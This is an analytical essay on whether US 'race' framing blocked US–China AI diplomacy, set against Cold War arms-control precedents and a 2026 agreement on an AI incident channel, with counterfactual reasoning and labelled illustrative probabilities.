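During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost twelve hours to reach officials in Washington in full. Two days later he announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a teletype line between their capitals. Neither had to give up a weapon for it, and both had just learned how dangerous a slow message could be. Six days later President John F. Kennedy gave a hostile speech in West Berlin, saying "Let them come to Berlin" to those who thought the West could work with the Communists.

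That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed banning all tests but could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes, and Moscow offered no more than three. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and banned those that each side could detect from a distance. Public fear of radioactive fallout gave all three governments another reason to sign. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

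Critics of race framing can point out that Kennedy had also tried to soften the rivalry. In a speech on 10 June, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev praised it to an American envoy. The speech may have helped the test ban, but Moscow had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, two months before the speech.

The space race fits the critics' argument better. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed that the two countries go to the moon together. Congress responded by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing without congressional consent, much as the Wolf Amendment later restricted work with China. The Soviet government had shown little interest, so the ban probably did not prevent a deal. But Congress was more willing to accept a hotline and a test ban than a joint moon landing, which was the goal of a contest that Americans openly called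 a race.

### Warships and missiles in 1972

American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the next year, and in May 1972 the two governments agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their manoeuvres. The agreement was possible because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and because it restricted how captains behaved, not how many ships either country built. Their officers met regularly to review complaints, and were still doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983.

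An AI incident channel could survive hostile language in the same way, but only if both governments kept it separate from their other disputes. Beijing did not keep its maritime safety talks with the United States separate in 2022, when it cancelled them.

The arms limits that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed on 26 May 1972 were much more ambitious. They restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had mined North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet ships were unloading supplies. Both leaders still wanted the agreement, because each country could by then destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and building missile defences threatened to start an expensive new round of competition. Each side could check compliance by counting the other's missile silos from satellites,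 which both promised not to interfere with. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding them.

The 1972 US–Soviet arms agreements are strong evidence that enemies can limit their weapons, but weaker evidence that they can do so while each believes it must win. By 1972 neither government expected a lead in missiles to bring lasting dominance. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Officials who expect a decisive strategic advantage from AI would see their position as closer to 1946 than to 1972.

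Hostility also delayed talks. Washington and Moscow had planned to announce missile talks in August 1968, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until November 1969. An observer in early 1969 might have concluded that agreement was impossible.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 alarmed Washington much as the Cuban crisis had, though far less severely. American officials also had to consider what would happen once a Chinese company offered a comparable model for anyone to download. Chinese officials, meanwhile, faced a foreign model they could not examine. Each government feared the other's models, but both had an interest in keeping such models away from criminals.

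Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing, although their governments were hardly friendly at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists what Washington had done shortly before the visit. It had imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and on Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the mayor of a Californian city of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

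The two governments described the visit differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the official accounts and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while the introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. The uncertainty was reasonable because the governments had agreed to talk but had not announced a date or an agenda.

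In July, Asia Times expected frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda at the September summit. Intellectual property was an American complaint about China, so the expected agenda included a dispute between the two countries as well as shared dangers.

### From the alert proposal to an agreed text

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty, and said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other.

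Li said only that the talks had been "not bad". The next day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on an incident line and that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months. Beijing had not yet publicly confirmed any of this. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, which it described as part of the trade consultations, Global Times reported.

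The official texts followed on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical. The two governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

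The race framing persisted when the governments published these texts. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). American companies were asking for some of what the governments were negotiating. In the week before the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because they valued AI for global competition.

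Beijing gave the agreement a broader purpose than preventing accidents, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported two days after the announcement. A government that hopes talks will help its AI industry may value them for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the exchange due in November

Bessent explained the American plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to hold exchanges on model testing and share good practice in keeping humans in control of the technology. He also warned against "illusions"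 about the differences between the two countries. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

Trump went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit three days after his administration tightened its chip controls. On 19 November he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, but granted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the United States and China to coordinate against AI's dangers. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports both positions and notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

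A president can refuse rules made by an international body and still want to hear from Beijing when a Chinese model goes wrong. Xinhua's longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), records that Trump himself proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence". But he mentioned it alongside farm products and energy, so he may have been thinking of business as much as of safety.

No public record of a separate AI session in November had appeared by early December, and the Chinese accounts of the presidents' meeting mention neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have let the date slip, or they may have held the session quietly around the summit, since He Lifeng attended the presidents' meeting and the September session had also been part of a larger event. The only new result either side announced concerned military AI. Reuters reported that Bessent told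 CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons because it also covers conventional operations, but Bessent is the only source for it. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

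### What the governments left open

| Subject | What is public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda of the dialogue | Both governments will exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether Beijing accepts model testing as a topic, which only Bessent has listed |
| Staffing of the incident channel | Both will set up the channel | Who will answer it, and whether it is working yet |
| Threshold for reporting | Washington proposed incidents that amount to national security events | Which incidents those are, and who decides |
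| Duty to respond | Bessent expects swift notification | Whether the other side must reply, share evidence or hold back from retaliating |
| Military AI | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement | What counts as a major action, and whether Beijing describes the agreement in the same way |

Most of these gaps appear in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the presidents met. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

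The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more precise about equipment than about when to use it. It named the cities through which the cable would run and obliged each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It said only that the line was for emergencies, but that was enough to make it useful. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would serve the same purpose if one government used it to tell the other that nobody had ordered a cyberattack.

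The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on firmer reporting rules in 1971, eight years after setting up the hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also promised to warn each other if their missile detection systems picked up unidentified objects. A serious AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, since a model that breaks into a computer network may leave no visible damage and its owner may not notice for weeks. The lack of a threshold for AI incidents after ten weeks is therefore not alarming. The missing staff are a more urgent problem, because without them nobody would receive a warning.

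### Four explanations of the agreement

A sudden danger best explains the timing. The Trump administration had ignored AI risk for more than a year, then put it on the summit agenda within weeks of hearing about Mythos. On this account, the 2024 Geneva talks led nowhere because the risks still seemed remote, especially to the Chinese side. The account is weaker on whether China shared the alarm. The clearest sign of Chinese alarm about Mythos, an article by the minister of state security, dates from September, four months after Xi had agreed to the dialogue. Beijing may have accepted in May because Washington had asked and talking required little of it.

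Bessent has credited the American lead for the talks, saying he doubted the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. A government confident of its lead has less to fear from exchanging information, and one that is behind has more reason to listen. But the United States was also ahead in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, when the meeting in Geneva produced nothing. Sullivan had already encountered the Trump team's lack of interest before the inauguration, so R1 did not cause it. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times give the opposite explanation, that Washington sought talks because it feared losing its lead. Both explanations flatter the country they come from, and there is little evidence for either.

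Friendlier relations between the two presidents are a more plausible cause, though they were not enough by themselves. In his November speech, Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries, and called their meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reports that Bessent portrayed the two leaders' ties as a genuine friendship. Such a friendship would help explain why Xi overlooked so many American sanctions, and why the AI talks took place within trade talks. This explanation implies that the 2024 effort failed because Biden was leaving office and Beijing had no reason to build a relationship with him. However, Biden and Xi had also calmed relations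 before the Geneva meeting. The trade truce between Trump and Xi dated from October 2025, but AI talks did not follow until after Mythos.

A dialogue that depends on two men may not outlast them. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms agreed in September as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

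The narrow agenda explains what the governments signed better than it explains why they met. An incident line doesn't restrict any model or require inspectors, and it benefits whichever side receives the warning. In Geneva, the Americans had wanted a general discussion of technical risks, and the Chinese had wanted to discuss chip controls. If the problem was the lack of a small, concrete proposal, an offer of an incident line might have worked two years earlier, but there is no public sign that anyone made one. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has said that cooperation might begin in a similarly modest way, with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder progress.

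These causes probably worked together. Mythos changed minds in Washington, the truce made it easy for Xi to accept, and the modest proposal gave both sides something to announce. The American lead adds least to the explanation.

These explanations have different implications for the argument that the race framing foreclosed cooperation. If Washington needed a shock before it would cooperate, the race framing may have meant it needed a larger one, because officials intent on winning had a motive to dismiss warnings. If good relations between the presidents mattered most, hostile talk about AI mattered less than whether the two men wanted a trade deal. If the size of the proposal was decisive, the race framing may have limited how much an American official could offer, but still left room for a smaller offer.

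### Delay, thinness and the absence of limits

The US and Chinese governments agreed on talks and an incident channel in 2026, while Washington was still promising to win the race. This refutes the claim that race framing permanently prevented agreement on such measures, just as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had refuted it for a shared statement. A critic could object that a channel without known staff is only a promise, and that the dialogue could still lapse as the Geneva talks did. But the claim was about what governments could agree to, so a later failure to keep the promise would need a separate explanation.

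The agreement might have been possible sooner. No technical obstacle prevented an incident line in 2024, and something other than Mythos could have persuaded the governments to set one up. A different administration might have acted on scientists' earlier warnings, though the Chinese government might still have considered those warnings academic.

The case that race framing limited the agreement's content is stronger. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails, and he said this was because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he also opposes global regulation on principle, so he might have refused further rules even if China had no AI industry. China has not published a more detailed draft, so it is unclear whether it would have signed one.

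Neither government is known to have proposed verified limits on AI in 2026, so whether they could agree on any remains untested. The most similar Cold War agreement depended on satellites that could count missiles and on two governments that had given up hope of winning. Limits on AI cannot yet be checked as reliably, and the American government still expects to win. Either obstacle might be enough to prevent an agreement, so while both remain, the lack of a treaty cannot show how much of the problem comes from the race framing.

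## What would have happened without the race framing

Washington was already talking about a race when US–China diplomacy on AI began, so there is no earlier period of that diplomacy without the race framing to compare. Claiming that the framing prevented an agreement means claiming that the two countries would have reached one without it. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that political scientists can't avoid such counterfactual claims when they have few cases and many possible causes. They can look for a real case in which the supposed cause was missing, or they can imagine one. The Cold War agreements are the nearest real cases, but Washington and Moscow were also trying to outdo each other, so we can learn little from those agreements about how rivals behave without talk of winning.

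### How to judge an imagined history

Scholars have proposed rules for telling serious counterfactuals from convenient ones. The best-known set is in Tetlock and Belkin (2020), a book first published in 1996. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) revised and extended those rules.

The imagined history should differ from the real one as little as possible. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, so we can reasonably ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many other changes that nobody could isolate the effect of democracy on the Cold War. Fearon expects single policy decisions to be easier to change in this way than broad ideas such as nationalism. The race framing is hard to study this way because it is an idea that many officials, companies and writers shared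 for years.

The imagined change must also be compatible with the facts held constant. Fearon calls this cotenability, a term he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An American government that had never worried about Chinese AI might also have thought AI less important, and so been less interested in talks about its dangers. A critic who removes the worry about China but keeps the worry about runaway AI has to explain why the government would have had the second worry without the first.

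Levy warns that if leaders passed over an option because they feared the reaction at home, imagining that they chose it requires more than a small change to history. This applies to the foreclosure argument because, if Biden didn't offer Beijing an incident line in 2024 for fear of Congress, a critic who says he could have offered one must also imagine a different Congress.

A counterfactual should state every causal link between the change and the result, because uncertainty builds up along the chain. If five steps must all happen and each has an 80 per cent chance if the previous one happens, the chance of the final result is about 33 per cent. Later events can also produce the original result by another route. Some historians think a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led Washington to escalate the Vietnam War. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said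 that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such attack would soon have come along.

If American race talk makes Beijing less willing to sign agreements, Beijing should be more willing when another country is the host. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain but declined to endorse the blueprint on military AI in Seoul. This is a weak test because the United States was present at both meetings.

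People tend to imagine alternative histories that prove them right. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, warn that hawks imagine a tougher America at each turning point and doves a gentler one. They interviewed 15 experts on US–China relations, divided American opinion into four schools, and estimated how each school would revise its forecasts if history had gone differently at four points. If Taiwan had prepared its defences better, for example, the school most worried about China would have put the chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years at 32 per cent instead of 39. None of the four changes made a likely future unlikely. These figures are three outsiders' estimates of what experts believe, and none of the changes concerned AI, but the results are a reason to doubt that any single American decision changed the course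 of the relationship.

### When several causes would each have been enough

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were present and each would have produced it alone. If a lamp has a broken bulb and the power is also off, replacing the bulb will not light the room, but the broken bulb would have kept the room dark even with the power on.

The US and China might not have held AI talks in the first half of 2025 even without the race framing. Trump's officials thought AI safety was a distraction, and they also wanted to beat China. Either attitude alone may have been enough to prevent talks. Verified limits also seem unlikely without the race framing, since the inspection tools did not exist and China wanted AI for growth. There is less reason to think that a second round of talks in the autumn of 2024 would have been missed anyway, because Wang Yi and Sullivan had agreed to hold one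 and the American election may only have postponed it.

Obstacles can also each lower the chance of agreement without ruling it out, in which case removing any one of them helps a little. Other obstacles show that the race framing was harmless only if at least one of them was sufficient by itself to prevent agreement, so defenders of the researchers can't establish this just by listing Taiwan, Congress, chips and verification, as they sometimes do. Critics can't show that the framing mattered just by adding it to a list of causes, a habit Fearon calls "loading up" explanations. He points out that when all the causes were present together, their presence alone cannot show which of them mattered.

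### Three alternative histories

The answer depends on what "without the race framing" means. The table gives a rough judgement of how three alternative histories, each with a different change, would have differed from what happened up to the end of 2026.

| | Researchers never publish their threat narratives | No chip rules in October 2022 | Officials present AI risk as shared from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
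| Regular talks | Little change | Beijing agrees some months sooner | Earlier first meeting; a second round in 2024 is more likely |
| Shared statement | Little change | Perhaps slightly sooner | Sooner, possibly in 2023 |
| Incident channel | Little change | Somewhat more likely before 2026 | Much more likely before 2026, but far from certain |
| Verified limits | None | None | None, but perhaps more research on how to verify them |

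### Without the researchers' narratives

In this alternative history, the researchers at CSET and the National Security Commission on AI write nothing that presents Chinese AI as a threat, and Aschenbrenner never publishes his essay. China's 2017 plan, the warnings from company heads, and the first Trump administration's measures all remain. By the end of 2020, that administration had blocked foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chip-making machines.

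The biggest difference would probably be in the chip rules. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in developing such policies. The decision to ban all sales of AI chips to China surprised even industry analysts. Without the researchers, the 2022 rules might have covered only equipment. But after ChatGPT's release, many people could see that AI depended on large numbers of chips, so someone else would probably have proposed a ban within a year or two.

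Without the race framing, the White House might also have been less interested in discussing loss of control with Beijing, an outcome that critics of the framing may not want. The Americans pushed for the Geneva talks, and Tarun Chhabra, who had come from CSET, helped lead their delegation. People from the same circle of researchers had brought both the chip controls and a concern about extreme AI risks into government. The administration probably hired them partly for their work on China, so without that work they might not have been there to raise the concern.

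### Without the chip rules of October 2022

It is easier to imagine history without one policy decision than without a body of writing, and the US export controls on chips could plausibly have been delayed. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022 but wanted them narrow. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment, were going slowly. American officials were in a hurry because Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100. Then Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, although they were not a direct response to it. If Pelosi had not gone, Biden might have decided to wait for the allies.

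The counterfactual has to start late, with Biden hesitating in the summer of 2022, so that the sanctions on Russia stay as they were. If nobody had drafted the rules at all, those sanctions would have changed too, because the plan for China led Sullivan to suggest using the same legal tool against Russia. Washington did so immediately after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Waiting would probably have delayed the rules without preventing them. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in January 2023, though they might have taken longer if Washington had not acted first. A Chinese balloon crossed the United States within days of their agreement. To reach the Geneva talks in May 2024 without chip rules, Biden would have had to overrule his own staff for a year and a half. Their support for restrictions was clear in 2023, when three agencies and the White House rejected a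 Commerce Department proposal to let Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800.

If Biden had held out anyway, Beijing's representatives in Geneva would have had much less to protest about, though the measures against Huawei and SMIC would have remained. The Chinese delegates who reportedly saw runaway AI as an academic concern would still have seen it that way. The meeting might have been friendlier and ended with a date for the next one, which would have had some value. But it is not clear that it would have produced an incident channel, because there is no public sign that anyone had proposed one.

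The effect on later years is harder to guess. Chinese companies could have bought as many H100s as they could afford, so their models would probably have been closer to the frontier. That might have led Beijing to take the dangers seriously sooner, but it might also have frightened Washington into racing harder.

### With AI presented as a shared danger from 2021

Most critics seem to have this alternative history in mind, and it requires the most changes to what actually happened. In 2021 ChatGPT did not exist and few officials expected AI to cause a catastrophe, so they would have needed a reason to talk about a shared danger. They would also have had to contradict their president. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), drawing on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, concludes that Biden often described relations with China in us-versus-them terms, especially early on,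 as part of a global contest between democracies and autocracies, and that technology was at the centre of his China strategy. Officials could hardly have made an exception for the most important technology, so avoiding the race framing would have required a different strategy as well as different speeches.

The same study finds that us-versus-them language hindered diplomacy between the two leaders, which is some of the best support for the critics' case. But that language was about political systems, not AI. Relations also improved in the second half of Biden's term, after his government put more effort into diplomacy, which suggests the damage was reversible.

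If Biden's officials had spoken of shared risk from the start, the two governments might have begun AI talks in 2022. Beijing would probably have suspended them that August, along with the climate talks. But by 2024, officials would have had more practice and less to fear from critics at home. A joint statement on nuclear weapons could also have come earlier, since Washington had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022. The biggest difference from what actually happened would be a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It needed no new technology, and someone in a government that saw AI accidents as a shared problem would probably have suggested it.

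Trump's return in 2025 could still have ended any cooperation, because his officials' indifference to AI safety did not come from Biden's speeches. Even a president who wants a deal has limited freedom. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reports that Trump's approval of chip sales to China drew criticism from both parties, including from the Republican senator John Kennedy, who complained that "all they're doing is helping China".

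Both governments would also have needed offices able to carry out an agreement. Asia Society finds that even in 2026 no American institution was clearly responsible for evaluating models or negotiating over their risks, and that many Chinese agencies had an interest in the subject but none was clearly in charge. Friendlier language in 2021 might have led the two governments to create such offices sooner, but they would still have taken time to build.

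### An illustration with invented numbers

All the numbers here are invented. They show how the argument works, and they are not estimates.

Suppose that for an incident channel to exist, an official in Washington must be able to propose it without facing politically ruinous attacks, and Beijing must be willing to accept it. If, with the race framing, the chance of the first condition is 0.4 and the chance of the second, given the first, is 0.5, then the chance of a channel is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the first chance rose to 0.6 without the framing and nothing else changed, the chance of a channel would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

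Verified limits also require that inspectors can check compliance without exposing too many secrets. If the chance of that is 0.1, the same increase in political room raises the chance of verified limits only from 0.02 to 0.03. The proportional gain is the same 50%, but it amounts to just one percentage point. Critics who say the framing made a treaty much less likely and defenders who say it made almost no difference could both be describing this result.

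So far Beijing has not reacted to the change in American language. The table adds two possible reactions.

| | Political room | Chinese willingness | Incident channel | Verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the race framing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Without it, Beijing unmoved | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Without it, Beijing more willing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| Without it, Beijing less willing | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

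If Beijing would have been more willing without the race framing, the framing lowered the chance of a channel by 22 percentage points instead of 10. Every extra 0.1 of Chinese willingness adds six points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the framing influenced willingness inside the Chinese government, which outsiders can barely observe. Even in the best case, the chance of a channel stays below one half.

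Without the race framing, the Chinese government might have felt less pressure and decided to wait for a better offer. If its willingness to cooperate had fallen to a third, the whole gain from greater political room in Washington would have disappeared.

These numbers also imply how often the framing would be to blame for a failure. With the framing, the channel fails in 80 of every 100 imagined cases. If Beijing would have been more willing without the framing, the channel would have succeeded in 22 of those 80 cases, or about 28 per cent. If Beijing's willingness would not have changed, the channel would have succeeded in 10 of the 80, or about 13 per cent. Both figures assume that removing the framing never causes a failure where the channel would otherwise have succeeded. The framing could therefore have considerably lowered the chance of a channel without being the most likely reason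 that any particular attempt failed.

A little evidence suggests that Beijing would have become more willing to cooperate. The Chinese participant whom Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai blamed the White House's race language for weakening the advocates of safety rules. A commentary in China Daily accused the Biden administration of rejecting cooperation on AI in favour of "competition and confrontation", though a state newspaper had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. But official Chinese complaints were mostly about trade restrictions, and Beijing agreed to talks in 2026 while the White House was still promising to win the AI race. If the race framing helped bring about the chip controls, it would also have affected Beijing's willingness indirectly, through those controls.

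### Two tests from process tracing

Imagining how events might have gone differently can show what an argument requires, but support for the argument has to come from evidence of what actually happened. Process tracing examines evidence from within a single case in detail to find out what caused what. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) distinguishes four tests, two of which are especially useful here. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night, but being in town does not prove guilt. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving a hypothesis, while failing it weakens the hypothesis only modestly, since most murderers are not caught holding the weapon.

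The race framing could have prevented the agreement only if it reached officials before the agreement failed. The general idea of a race easily meets this condition. Mateusz notes that the House Armed Services Committee was recommending in 2020 that America focus on winning "the AI race". The more extreme idea, that the winner would dominate the world, is harder to blame for the outcome in Geneva, because it became prominent only in 2024 and Aschenbrenner's essay came out after the meeting.

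The other hoop test is whether both governments had some interest in the agreement that the framing supposedly prevented. A second round of talks passes, since Wang and Sullivan had agreed to it. It is uncertain whether an incident channel before 2026 passes, because neither government is known to have suggested one. Verified limits fail on the present evidence, since American officials had ruled out even a joint statement before the Geneva talks began. A critic can reply that the framing stopped officials from proposing limits at all, but would need separate evidence to show this.

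The clearest evidence that the race framing prevented cooperation would be a dated memo or email in which an American official dropped a proposal to Beijing because it would look like losing the race, or minutes in which Chinese officials turned down talks and gave American race talk as the reason. No such record is known to be public. Reporters can uncover proposals that officials killed, as they did with the Commerce Department's proposal on the A800, but that one concerned chip sales and the source did not say why it failed. Aalok Mehta has said that American policymakers avoided formal talks because they saw a winner-takes-all race. This is closer to the evidence critics need, but he was describing a general attitude and named no abandoned proposal.

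The missing memo should count for little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the framing killed a proposal, and that if it did, there is a 10 per cent chance that a record of it would be public by now. Not having seen a record should lower the 50 per cent only to about 47 per cent. In a note added to the article in 2019, Collier recommends this kind of graded reasoning over strict pass-or-fail verdicts, and points out that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. A memo showing that Trump's officials refused talks because they thought AI safety was foolish would support the rival account for 2025, but it would not rule out the race framing if they thought so because they wanted to win.

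Better evidence may come from government archives. The public can request a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030, but the government can keep national security papers closed for much longer. Chinese records will probably stay closed even longer.
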